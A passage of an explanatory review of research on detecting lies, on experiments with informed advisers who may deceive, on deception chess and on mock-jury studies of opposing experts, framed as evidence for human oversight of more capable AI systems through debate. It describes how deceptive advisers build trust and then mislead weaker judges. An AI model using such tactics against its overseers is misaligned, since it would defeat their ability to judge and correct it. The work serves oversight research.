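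Making people more suspicious doesn't seem to make them better at detecting lies. They catch more lies but also reject more truths, which is the general skepticism described earlier. Stel and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* that people they had made distrustful did worse than chance. Levine doubted this because hundreds of earlier results contradict it. Stel and colleagues defended the finding in their *Response*, suggesting that distrust had made their judges rely on false signs. The two sides disagree about whether distrust makes judges less accurate, but neither claims that it improves their overall accuracy. Naturally distrustful people have no advantage either. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) cites a large replication in which more trusting people believed more statements but were neither more nor less accurate.

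### Better judges and better training

Hartwig and Bond cite a 2008 analysis by Bond and DePaulo which found that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies. This suggests that courts or AI developers could not simply choose judges who are reliably good at it. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* similarly found, from more than 45,000 judgments, that differences between judges explained less than 0.01 percent of the variation in accuracy, while differences between individual statements explained 21 percent. Judges did differ in how readily they called something a lie, and they differed greatly in confidence, so a very confident judge is no more likely to be right. *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* (2026) also notes that people tend to overestimate their ability to detect deception.

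Professional experience doesn't help people much in detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which ordinary people judged the same statements as police officers, trial judges, psychiatrists, auditors or others whose work exposes them to lies. The professionals did slightly worse, by 0.025 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Bond and DePaulo's wider set of studies, professionals were somewhat less inclined to believe people.

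Training helps a little. In the most recent of three meta-analyses, Hauch and colleagues (2014) combined 30 studies and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis found accuracy of 58 percent with training and 54 percent without. Levine points out that this is the difference between judging 12 out of 20 statements correctly and judging 11.

Levine also suspects that training mostly makes people more cynical. In figures he cites, trained judges caught 55 percent of lies, compared with 49 percent without training, but recognised 56 percent of truths, compared with 58. By the same formulas as before, sensitivity rises from about 0.18 to 0.28, and the bias towards believing people almost disappears. So part of the gain in catching lies seems to reflect a better ability to tell lies from truths, but trained judges are still poor lie detectors.

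Even that gain may have little to do with what the training teaches. In a 2005 experiment, Levine and his colleagues taught one group four signs that research had linked to lying, taught another group four signs that it hadn't, and gave a third group no training. The group taught the useless signs did better than the untrained group, and the group taught the research-based signs did worst. When the researchers checked the recordings, they found that three of the four research-based signs were associated with telling the truth among these speakers. They then taught people signs that did indicate lying in the recordings. Accuracy was 58 percent with this training, 56 percent with useless signs and 50 percent with no training. Perhaps any training makes people pay closer attention.

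### Questions and evidence

Judges can detect lies much better when they have something to compare a statement with. In everyday life, people rarely catch a lie from the way someone tells it. Bond and DePaulo describe research in which people recalled how they had discovered lies. They usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. In the standard experiment, people must decide on the spot, so they can't use information that emerges later.

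Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, recommends ignoring people's demeanor and investigating before interviewing them. Interviewers who already have evidence can use a technique called strategic use of evidence, which Hartwig and colleagues taught to police interviewers in a 2006 study. For example, a manager might have footage of an employee entering a room from which a laptop later disappeared. If she shows him the footage first, he can make up an innocent reason for being there. If she first asks where he went that afternoon, a thief may well leave out the room, while an innocent person has no reason to. Comparing his answer with the footage then gives her evidence about his honesty that she could not get from his manner.

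Checkable details can also help judges detect lies. An honest person can often mention a receipt, a phone call or a witness, while a liar who names one risks having the judge check it. Some methods count these details without checking them. Levine thinks it is better to check them and ask whether each one makes sense given what else the judge knows. He also advises judges to revise their opinion as new evidence appears.

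In a trial at international airports, security agents spent two weeks learning either to spot suspicious behaviour or to question passengers about what they had said. The researchers then sent people posing as passengers through security. According to Levine (2018), the agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3 percent of them, while those who asked questions caught about two-thirds. This difference is far larger than any gain from training in nonverbal signs. However, it is a gain in sensitivity only if the questioners didn't also stop far more genuine passengers.

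*Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) discusses a technique for cases where there may be nothing to check a person's statement against. The interviewer asks for someone's opinion, then asks them to play devil's advocate and argue against it. Someone who lied the first time is now arguing for their real view and may have more to say. This seems unlikely to work on a trained debater, who can argue equally well for either side.

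Researchers disagree about how large these gains are. Bogaard and colleagues say that methods for analysing what people say can reach about 70 percent accuracy. Bond and DePaulo were wary of such figures because when unaided judges scored around 70 percent, it was usually on a small number of statements or for only some of the judges, and they thought chance was the most likely explanation. Levine's point about overfitting also calls for caution when researchers choose the signs after seeing the statements. It applies less to the laptop example, because the footage contradicts the thief's story however he behaves.

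Even 70 percent accuracy would be too low for many purposes. If judges were right about 70 percent of lies and 70 percent of truths, and one statement in twenty was a lie, they would make 35 correct accusations and 285 false ones per 1,000 statements.

People also seem to detect lies better when they know the kind of situation the speaker is describing. Levine (2022) cites Reinhard and colleagues (2011) on this point. Their title, *Listening, not watching*, suggests that familiarity helps because someone who knows the situation can judge the story itself. A regular visitor to a museum might notice that a supposed visit includes a room that closed last year. A nonexpert listening to an expert lacks this kind of knowledge. A programmer would spot the false answer to the earlier code puzzle at once, but a non-programmer may find both experts' accounts plausible. She would have to rely on checks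 that don't require understanding the code, such as running it.

### From student liars to expert advocates

The 54 percent figure comes from experiments in which speakers described ordinary events or opinions that the judges could easily understand. Most of the speakers were not experts. They made no technical argument, and no opponent challenged them the way lawyers challenge expert witnesses in court. The figure therefore does not estimate how often a nonexpert would pick the right side in a technical dispute.

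An expert who plans to lie may also be harder to catch than these speakers were. Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly worse at detecting lies when the speaker had time to prepare. In studies that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges detected lies slightly better when speakers were more motivated. But comparisons across the whole literature suggested that motivated speakers look less honest whether or not they are lying, which could make an honest expert with a lot at stake less believable.

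Someone who could detect every lie would still miss an expert's sincere mistakes. These experiments also provide little evidence about misleading omissions, which *Verbal Indicators of Omission Lies* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2026) describes as common but seldom studied.

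## Experiments with informed advisers who may lie

In most lie-detection experiments, the speaker knows nothing that the judge needs to know. But political scientists and economists have run experiments in which the judge must answer a question, the advisers know more about it than she does, and some advisers gain if she gets it wrong. Those by Boudreau and McCubbins come closest to the models of competing advocates described earlier.

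### One friendly expert and one hostile one

The participants were 324 people taking undergraduate classes at a large public university. They had 60 seconds to answer each maths problem, taken from the SAT, the American college admission test, by choosing "a" or "b". A right answer earned them 50 cents, a wrong one cost them 50 cents, and they could leave a problem blank at no cost.

A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter drew two participants at random before each problem to act as experts. She showed both the right answer, and each chose whether to report "a" or "b" to the rest. The "friendly" expert gained 50 cents for each participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. For the "hostile" expert, the payments were reversed. Usually 11 participants answered, so each expert could win or lose up to $5.50.

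Participants knew that one expert was friendly and the other hostile, but not which was which. They sat behind partitions and the experimenter passed on the reports, so they couldn't judge the experts by voice or manner. They couldn't judge by reputation either, because the experimenter drew the experts again for each problem.

Boudreau and McCubbins then varied the rules. In some conditions, experts paid a fine for lying. In others, the experimenter checked their reports and replaced any false one with the right answer before passing it on. She did this either every time or half the time, depending on the roll of a die. Sometimes an expert whose lie she caught also paid a fine. In the last two conditions, the experts gave reasons and answered each other. The table shows the estimated changes, with "n.s." for those that were not statistically significant.

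| Condition | Experts' truthfulness, compared with competition alone (points) | Participants' accuracy, compared with control (points) | Earnings per problem, compared with control (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 (n.s.) | +6 (n.s.) |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 | +29 |
| $5 fine | +45 | +50 | +25 |
| $1 fine | +41 | +51 | +23 |
| Always checked | +22 (n.s.) | +54 | +24 |
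| Always checked, $1 fine | +46 | +58 | +30 |
| Always checked, $2 fine | always truthful | +60 | +34 |
| Checked half the time | +5 (n.s.) | +23 | +1 (n.s.) |
| Checked half the time, $1 fine | +41 | +46 | +19 |
| Checked half the time, $2 fine | +35 | +40 | +13 |
| Reasons, free | −11 (n.s.) | +44 | +13 |
| Reasons, $1 each time | −5 (n.s.) | +43 | +15 |

Earnings are a safer measure than accuracy of how well people judged. A blank counts as a wrong answer in the accuracy score, so someone who guesses at a problem she would otherwise have skipped can raise her accuracy without, on average, earning more. This probably happened a lot. A gain of 60 points is possible only if the control group was right at most 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that people left many problems blank.

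### When the experts agree

Competition alone did not reliably help. Participants earned about 6 cents more per problem than the control group, and that could be chance. The paper's abstract is more positive, and one of its analyses does find a significant gain in accuracy, but the gain depended on what the experts happened to report. When both gave the right answer, participants earned about 25 cents more than on other problems. When they didn't, participants earned slightly less than people who had heard no experts at all. (The 14 points in the table appear to cover only these less helpful cases.)

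Boudreau and McCubbins think participants followed a rule of thumb: believe the experts whenever they agree. This works if, for example, the friendly expert tells the truth on 98 problems out of 100 and the hostile one on 20, independently of each other. Both will be right on about 20 problems and both wrong on between one and two, so an answer they agree on is right about 92 percent of the time. They disagree on the other 79 problems, and the participant can't tell whom to believe. If she would have been right 60 percent of the time alone, the rule raises her accuracy to about 67 percent.

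In the experiment, both experts gave the wrong answer only twice. The paper's estimates imply that both told the truth in roughly a quarter of cases.

A hostile expert who expects people to trust agreement should always lie, so that he never agrees with the friendly expert and the rule never applies. The rule worked here because some hostile experts told the truth when they had no financial reason to, and the researchers did not establish why. In an AI debate, the advocates must defend opposing answers, so the judge can't use the rule. The relevant result is that unsupported claims did not help people when the experts disagreed.

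### Fines and checks

A $15 fine should always be enough to keep the hostile expert honest, because he could gain at most $11 by lying. For each of the 11 participants he moves from the right answer to the wrong one, he gains 50 cents instead of losing 50, a difference of a dollar. With a $1 fine, he profits from a lie if it moves at least two people. Yet experts who faced the $1 fine were nearly as truthful as those who faced the $15 fine, and participants did nearly as well.

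One possible reason is that most people will solve an easy problem anyway, so a liar pays a dollar and misleads hardly anyone. But the participants were students playing for a few dollars, and the experimenter caught every lie. We can't infer from this result what fine would deter an expert witness who has a career at stake and a good chance of not being caught.

Checking without a fine had little effect on the experts, which makes sense because an expert whose lie the experimenter replaced was no worse off than if he had told the truth. Participants still did well when the experimenter checked every report, because they heard the right answer twice whatever the experts had chosen to say.

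When the experimenter checked half the time, she checked both reports or neither, so participants heard two true reports at least half the time. Anyone who trusted matching reports should have earned far more than the control group, but on average participants earned only a cent more. They did benefit when both reports were true, but when the reports conflicted, they earned about 25 cents less per problem than people who heard conflicting reports under competition alone. Perhaps some of them believed a false report because they thought the experimenter had checked it, although they could have worked out that she hadn't, since two checked reports would have been the same. If this explanation is right, occasional checks can make unchecked lies more convincing.

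Even constant checking did not produce perfect scores. In an earlier experiment by Boudreau with a single expert, whose reports the experimenter always corrected, participants answered 83 percent of problems correctly. In another experiment, which she and McCubbins cite, people predicted "heads" only 86 percent of the time, even though they would be paid for that prediction however the coin landed. When the experimenters asked people why they had ignored reports that had to be true, some said they were bored, had made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen. Such small shortfalls may therefore have nothing to do with deception.

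Both remedies need someone who already knows the right answer, and an overseer of a more capable AI system may not have such a person. Some AI debates use guaranteed quotations, a weaker kind of verification that avoids this problem because software can confirm that a passage is genuine without assessing what it proves.

### When the experts give reasons

The conditions with reasons are the most relevant to debate. The first expert chose an answer and gave a reason for it, either selected from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or written in his own words. The second expert read this and replied with an answer and a reason of his own. Each had three turns, and neither could change his answer. Participants then read a transcript and had 60 seconds to decide.

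Giving reasons did not make the experts more truthful. The friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so they disagreed on every problem and the rule about agreement was useless. Participants still earned 13 to 15 cents more per problem than the control group. Charging the experts a dollar for each turn made no significant difference.

Under cheap-talk reasoning, the exchange should help only if a participant can check a reason for herself, which she often can in maths. If one expert says 4 solves the equation and the other says 6, she can try both numbers. She might also notice a bad step in an argument without knowing the answer. The gain from the exchange gives some support to the idea that lies are easier to refute than to tell, but participants could see the whole problem and had studied this kind of maths at school. The gain was also smaller than with fines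 or constant checking, which raised earnings by 23 to 34 cents.

### Weaker judges and harder problems

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to examine who benefited and on which problems. They split participants at the median SAT maths score. The stronger half had scored 680 or more, which put them in the top tenth of test-takers nationally. The weaker half had scored between 450 and 660, though many were still well above the national average. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the control group got it right.

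| Estimated earnings per problem (cents) | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competition alone | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 fine | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $5 fine | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| $1 fine | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Always checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Checked half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
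| Reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Reasons, $1 each time | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

These are estimates from a statistical model, which is why one is above the possible maximum of 50 cents.

Under competition alone, weaker participants earned much less than stronger ones. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that fines, checks and reasons each closed this gap, because it was no longer statistically significant in those conditions. Their data support this conclusion for fines, but much less clearly for reasons. The gap was 7 cents when reasons were free and 11 cents when experts had to pay for them, compared with 7 cents in the control group. The estimates for reasons are less precise, so a gap of the same size is no longer statistically significant. Exchanging reasons did raise both groups' earnings, by between 15 and 19 cents.

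The gap between easy and hard problems was harder to close. Constant checking and the $1 fine both closed it, but the $5 and $15 fines left a significant gap. Those larger fines did raise earnings on hard problems from 2 cents to 34 and 40 cents, respectively. When the experimenter checked only half the time, participants lost money on hard problems.

When the competing experts also gave reasons, participants earned 41 to 45 cents on easy problems, compared with 25 cents under competition alone. On hard problems, reasons made little difference (12 cents, compared with 13). These comparisons may slightly understate the benefit of reasons, because the experts sometimes agreed under competition alone, which helped participants, and reasons may have made up for the loss of that help. Still, the exchange helped most on problems that participants could nearly have solved themselves. Boudreau and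 McCubbins suggest that on hard problems the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the experts merely accused each other of lying. Either explanation would be discouraging for human oversight of AI systems, since people need the most help with the questions they find hardest.

### Advisers who come back

A judge who hears from the same adviser repeatedly can see how the advice changes, but it isn't obvious what she should conclude. An adviser who never changes his mind may be biased, and one who keeps changing it may not know much. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, tested this on 262 people recruited through a Japanese university.

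The task was to guess whether a hidden pot was blue or red. A blue pot held three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot held three red and two blue. In each round, the adviser drew three balls, putting each one back, and then told the guesser "blue" or "red". The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, so an attentive adviser would gradually become more certain of its colour. Nobody learned the colour until the end. Unbiased advisers gained when the guesser was right, while biased advisers gained whenever she guessed one particular colour. Depending on the condition, the chance that an adviser was unbiased was 50, 80 or 100 percent.

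A guesser with no information of her own should always follow the advice. In the first round, an unbiased adviser who reports the majority colour is right about 65 percent of the time, and a biased one is right half the time. If the two are equally likely, the advice is right about 57 percent of the time, which is still better than chance. But when the adviser was a person who might be biased, guessers followed the advice only about 75 percent of the time.

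Guessers were less likely to follow advice that had just changed or that they had heard many times in a row. When they knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer put them off but changes still did. This fits the idea that they took repetition as a sign of bias and change as a sign of ignorance. After the game, guessers who had seen more changes thought it more likely that their adviser was unbiased, even though changes had made them less likely to follow the advice.

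Their doubts about changes in advice had some basis. In about 90 percent of their decisions, unbiased human advisers reported the majority colour of the latest three balls, and they changed their advice more often than a computer program that used all the draws. But this doesn't justify ignoring their advice, because even the latest three balls are better evidence than none.

In some conditions, guessers could draw one ball of their own each round. These guessers followed wrong advice less often and were right at least as often overall, even though a single ball gives the right colour only 60 percent of the time. Kamijo and colleagues, who call this draw a "sanity check", had worried that it would lead people to reject good advice. Without it, guessers who knew that the adviser might be biased had trouble telling an honest mistake from an attempt to mislead them.

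Guessers trusted the computer program somewhat more than a human adviser, although they knew that it made mistakes and might be biased. The difference was largest, about 15 percentage points, when the adviser was biased. So guessers trusted the program more without becoming better at telling when to trust it. The program was also simple, and the researchers had explained its rules to the guessers, so it was quite unlike an AI system that can argue.

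### Lying to get noticed

Guessers in that experiment got no feedback. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, found that a liar did well even when judges could see after each round who had been right. In seven studies with 802 participants, each client chose one of two advisers to place a bet for her on black or white. She then saw what the other adviser would have recommended and which colour won. Both advisers were computer-controlled and had the same evidence. One always reported it honestly. The other was honest when the client had chosen him, but when she had chosen his rival and the evidence was weak, he recommended the less likely colour.

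Suppose the evidence gives black a 55 percent chance. The client has chosen the honest adviser, who says black, while the liar says white. If black wins, the client is satisfied and stays, so the liar has lost nothing. But 45 percent of the time white wins, and the client sees that she would have won with the other adviser. Clients were generally most likely to switch after this kind of round. Once she switches, the liar tells the truth, so both advisers say the same thing and she has little reason to switch back.

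Over 20 rounds, clients increasingly chose the adviser who lied, although he was never more accurate than the other adviser. The shift was strongest when the evidence was weakest. It also occurred in groups of five who voted on an adviser and in pairs who discussed the choice, but it was not statistically significant in one of the seven studies. Clients lost little by preferring the liar because he advised them honestly once they had chosen him. A less restrained adviser could gain influence by lying in the same way and then abuse it.

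### Deception chess

Amateurs have played a few informal chess games that more closely resemble the problem of overseeing a more capable system. A weak player gets advice from three stronger ones. One wants him to win and the other two secretly want him to lose. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, played in 2023 against a computer program. The weak player was rated roughly 850 and the advisers nearer 1,550, a gap at which the stronger player almost always wins.

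The weak player won. He judged the moves rather than the advisers, avoided positions that looked risky, and took it as a good sign when all three advisers agreed. He felt he was playing better than he would have alone, but when he had to identify the honest adviser, he gave a 70 percent probability that it was one of the liars.

That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray the player later, but the game ended before he could because the computer played so badly. He did talk the player out of a strong-looking queen move by making up a risk that the queen would be trapped. Later analysis showed that the risk was real and that the honest adviser, who had supported the move, was wrong. The honest adviser later recommended a sacrifice that would have simplified the win, but everyone rejected it because it looked like sabotage. Afterwards, the honest adviser wondered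 whether he should have held back good moves that looked suspicious.

In a second game, a newcomer to chess had advisers who were much further above him in skill. He identified both liars but lost after running short of time and capturing a piece that the honest adviser had begged him not to take. Two games with different players, a clock and some confusion over the rules can't show how often either outcome would occur. They do illustrate that knowing whom to trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions.

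An honest but weak adviser can be mistaken for a deceiver. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes a game in which several AI models chose chess moves together after a warning that one of them might be an impostor. None of them was, but one model kept placing pieces on the wrong squares in its analysis, and three others unanimously accused it of deceiving them.

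## Mock-jury studies of cross-examination and opposing experts

The students who heard experts argue over maths problems had learned that kind of maths at school, so they could check some of the experts' reasoning. Jurors usually can't do this when experts disagree about, say, what caused a birth defect. American law still relies on jurors to recognise bad science once a lawyer or another expert has pointed out its flaws.

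Justice Blackmun's opinion for the US Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) set out this view. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug causes such defects. The families' eight experts also had impressive credentials, and they relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and reanalyses of earlier data. The Court held that trial judges must exclude unreliable scientific evidence. It called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence."

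Trial judges and attorneys often miss flaws in research, so these safeguards matter a lot. The burden-of-proof instructions probably help little, because they tell jurors how sure they must be before finding for one side, not how to tell good research from bad. At best, they change jurors' bias. Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*, also cites a survey of people called for jury duty in which fewer than a third of those who had served on criminal cases knew which side had to prove its case.

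### Sensitivity or skepticism

Psychologists test cross-examination and contrary evidence by staging several versions of the same trial. The expert's research is sound in one version and has a flaw that a scientist would recognise in another. Some of the mock jurors who see each version are also shown a possible remedy, such as a cross-examination about the flaw.

Suppose that without cross-examination, 60 percent of jurors side with the expert whether the expert's research is sound or flawed. If cross-examination lowers this to 40 percent for the flawed research and leaves it at 60 percent for the sound research, it has made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the research. If it lowers both figures to 45 percent, it has only made jurors more skeptical in general. An experiment that included only the flawed research could not distinguish these effects, because support for the expert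 would fall in both cases.

Cross-examination can damage an expert's credibility even when the expert doesn't deserve it. Austin describes a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders in which a lawyer opened with a question attacking the expert's credibility. Mock jurors then found the expert less credible, even if the expert denied the accusation or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic did not hurt the alleged victim's credibility. Perhaps jurors felt able to judge her testimony directly but needed some other way to judge the expert's.

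Without help, jurors notice few flaws in research. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave participants either a sound study or one with one of three flaws. Participants rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound (some other difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the result. When the study had no control group, they also thought the defendant was more likely to be guilty if a journal had published the study. Austin cites an experiment by Schweitzer and Saks in which people were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assumed that the trial judge had already checked it.

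### Flaws that jurors can learn to see

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) ran an early test of whether cross-examination helps jurors recognize flawed research. Students watched a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist presented research with either good or poor construct validity (how well it measured what it claimed to measure). A lawyer questioned her either about her methods or about matters such as her qualifications. The questions about methods did not help the students tell good research from bad. The students relied instead on simpler signs, such as who took part in the study, and found a study of office workers more persuasive than one of undergraduates.

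Austin and Kovera (2015) had more success with a longer cross-examination and a simpler flaw. Their expert testified about eyewitness memory, and her study either had a control group or lacked one. Students who heard the lawyer question her methods rated the study as more valid when it had a control group. Students who heard him attack her credentials rated it highly whether or not it had one. However, Austin also says the questioning strengthened a distinction that participants already made without it. She suspects that the flaw may have been easier to see for psychology students than for other people.

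The most disappointing result came from Chorn and Kovera (2019), which Palo Alto University summarises in *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* Chorn first reported the jury experiment in her dissertation, under the name Austin. In the experiment, 192 mock jurors from the general public watched a trial lasting about 75 minutes. A former pupil was suing a Board of Education for negligence because it had put him in remedial classes and kept him there. A psychologist testified about the intelligence test she had given him in kindergarten.

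The test was sound in one version. In another, the psychologist already knew that the school expected a low score, which could have affected how she gave or marked the test. In a third, the test gave less consistent results, with reliability scores between 0.70 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 in the other versions. Then either a lawyer or the trial judge asked the psychologist to explain these issues and how they affected her test, or a lawyer asked only about her credibility and general debates over intelligence testing.

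On a seven-point scale of scientific quality, jurors rated the sound test 4.5, the test by the psychologist with expectations 4.2, and the less reliable test 4.6. Questions about the science did not significantly affect these ratings or the verdicts, regardless of who asked them.

Most jurors remembered the relevant facts but did not seem to know how to interpret them. Of those who heard that the psychologist expected a low score, 86 percent remembered it afterwards. Most of those who heard about the less reliable test could pick out the right range of scores.

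Still, this experiment is weaker evidence against cross-examination than it first appears:

- Austin describes the lower reliability scores as acceptable, so jurors who didn't mark the test down may not have made a mistake.
- Verdicts were about the same whether or not jurors heard the psychologist at all. A flaw in her test could therefore hardly have changed them.
- The design divided the jurors into nine groups of about 21, which is too few to detect a modest benefit.

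Chorn and Kovera suggest that ordinary people may simply be more familiar with control groups than with the other flaws. Another reason may be that jurors need less experience to see why a missing control group matters. If everyone in a study took a pill and most of them recovered, a juror who learns that there was no control group can ask how many would have recovered anyway, and see that the conclusion doesn't follow. But if she learns that a psychologist expected a low score, she still needs to know whether such expectations typically change a score by one point or by twenty. She also can't judge a reliability of 0.73 unless she knows what good tests achieve. Cross-examination seems to help least when jurors need experience to weigh the facts it gives them.

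Even when jurors recognise the better evidence, they may not act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated testimony based on research as stronger and more credible than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently reflect these ratings.

### Talking it over

Most of these experiments stop before the jurors deliberate. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, asked 192 students to deliberate in 32 juries of six. In the mock case, a worker claimed that chemicals called PCBs had given him colon cancer, and two experts presented conflicting rat studies. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none. The better study supported the worker in half the trials and the company in the other half. The researchers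 counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the better study.

Lawyers always questioned both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for each side. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer question the expert with the weaker study about that study's flaws. The table shows how jurors then rated the experts' credibility on a scale from 1 to 6.

| What the lawyers asked about | Expert | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
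|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, pay and flaws | Better study | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Credentials, pay and flaws | Weaker study | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| Credentials and pay only | Better study | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Credentials and pay only | Weaker study | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Jurors who had just heard about the flaws found the two experts almost equally credible. A clear difference emerged only after they had deliberated. Their trust in the better expert rose while their trust in the weaker one fell, so they had become more sensitive to the difference between the experts rather than more skeptical in general. This suggests that experiments without deliberation may underestimate the effect of cross-examination.

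The effect on verdicts is harder to assess. Salerno and colleagues combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 to 22, where 22 meant complete confidence in the accurate verdict. In their statistical model, questions about the flaws clearly raised scores, by about four points. But the raw averages after deliberation differed by only one point, 17.5 with those questions and 16.5 without them.

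Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About a fifth ran out of time, so roughly as many must have agreed on the wrong verdict as on the accurate one. This is hard to reconcile with the individual jurors' scores, which were mostly on the accurate side.

Of the juries' comments about the experts, 80 percent concerned the research itself and 14 percent concerned things like pay and credentials, which the researchers had made similar for both experts. Yet juries were more likely to agree with the jurors who favoured the accurate verdict when those jurors made more comments of the second kind. Salerno and colleagues think that such comments helped persuade people who did not respond to arguments about methods. If so, these juries reached the right verdict partly for irrelevant reasons, which might as easily have favoured the wrong side.

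The researchers had also chosen students who scored high or low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard. McAuliff and Kovera (2008) had found in an earlier experiment that only jurors with high scores responded to a missing control group. In the PCB case, deliberation seemed to make low scorers less accurate if they had heard only about pay and credentials, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. High scorers showed no such decline.

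Salerno had earlier found almost the reverse, in an experiment the Fahs-Beck Fund summarises in *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021). Fifty-five students heard one high-quality and one low-quality expert, with or without cross-examination. Deliberation moved their ratings towards the better expert. This effect was largest for students with a low need for cognition, especially when they had heard no cross-examination. Attacks on pay and credentials might explain the different results, since they could distract people who don't enjoy technical arguments. With only 55 students, the difference could also be due to chance.

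A bigger limitation of both experiments is that lawyers questioned only the weaker expert about research methods. In a real trial, the opposing lawyer would look for flaws in the better study too, and almost every study has some. The experiments did not test whether jurors could distinguish a serious flaw from a trivial one that a skilled lawyer had made sound serious.

### When a second expert disagrees

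An opposing expert might explain a flaw in research better than a lawyer can. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this by giving mock jurors a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial. Depending on the version, the defence expert's research was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. In some versions she was the only expert. In others, the prosecution called its own expert, who sometimes explained what was wrong with her methods.

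Levett and Kovera found that jurors who read the prosecution expert's testimony were more likely to convict, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. It made no difference whether the prosecution expert discussed her methods. The testimony made jurors more skeptical of the defence expert in general, but no better at distinguishing sound research from flawed research.

Mock jurors were a little more sensitive to research quality in a 2009 experiment on sexual harassment. When the opposing expert discussed the methods, jurors rated the study with a control group as more valid than the one without, and thought the expert who presented it more competent. But their verdicts did not reflect this difference. They were again less inclined to side with the first expert when a second one testified.

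Kovera suggests in *Expert Evidence* that when experts disagree, jurors think of them as "hired guns" and of the science as unsettled. This helps the side with the worse evidence. A company that faces a sound study might weaken its effect by finding an expert who will dispute it, even if his criticisms are poor. The result resembles the advice of cheap-talk theory that a judge should ignore two claims she can't check. But if one expert has offered evidence she could have assessed, ignoring both means losing that evidence.

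A second expert can undo what the first taught. Austin reviews research by Cutler and Penrod in which jurors who heard one expert on eyewitness memory became better at telling good viewing conditions from bad ones. When another expert disputed the research on eyewitness memory, jurors became more suspicious of the eyewitness and less responsive to the viewing conditions. Devenport and Cutler (2004) found that an opposing expert also lowered jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

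Jones and Kovera (2015) got a better result by changing how the second expert explained the flaws in the study. According to Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science, *Making Science Clear in Court*, the expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws one at a time and show how they undermined the conclusion. This time the opposing testimony helped jurors respond to the quality of the research. Jurors no longer had to work out for themselves why a flaw mattered, which may have been the obstacle in the intelligence-test case. But a dishonest expert could prepare an equally clear demonstration, so the method may depend on jurors being able to check each step.

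Some courts in Australia and Canada have tried having the two opposing experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At the trial, the experts testify together about the remaining disagreements and can question each other. Like the AI debates that follow a single disputed branch, this narrows what the jurors have to decide, but they may still not understand the remaining disagreements.

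### Judging the expert instead of the evidence

Jurors who can't follow the research may look for other reasons to trust an expert. In an earlier version of the PCB trial, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) had an expert testify either in technical language or in plain English. His credentials influenced jurors when he used technical language, and the content of his testimony influenced them when he used plain English. This may partly explain why credentials sway jurors, and it suggests that having experts testify in plain English would be an easy way to reduce that effect.

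Information about an expert helps only if it relates to how often the expert is right. Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, describe experiments by Schweitzer in which a forensic scientist's experience seemed to influence jurors more than whether anyone had validated the method. When the scientist admitted that the analysis could contain errors, the admission weakened bite-mark evidence but made fingerprint evidence seem more credible. Schweitzer thought jurors might have trusted fingerprints more from the start.

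Test results are a more direct guide to accuracy than years of experience. In two experiments by Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, with 1,398 and 1,420 participants, a forensic examiner matched a bite mark or a fingerprint to the defendant. Some participants learned how he had done on tests that laboratories hide among ordinary cases. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, reports in *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (2020) that participants who learned he had made six mistakes in the past year convicted less often than the others. Even so, 65 percent of them in one experiment and 71 percent in the other convicted on his evidence. A perfect record led to more convictions than no information in only one of the experiments.

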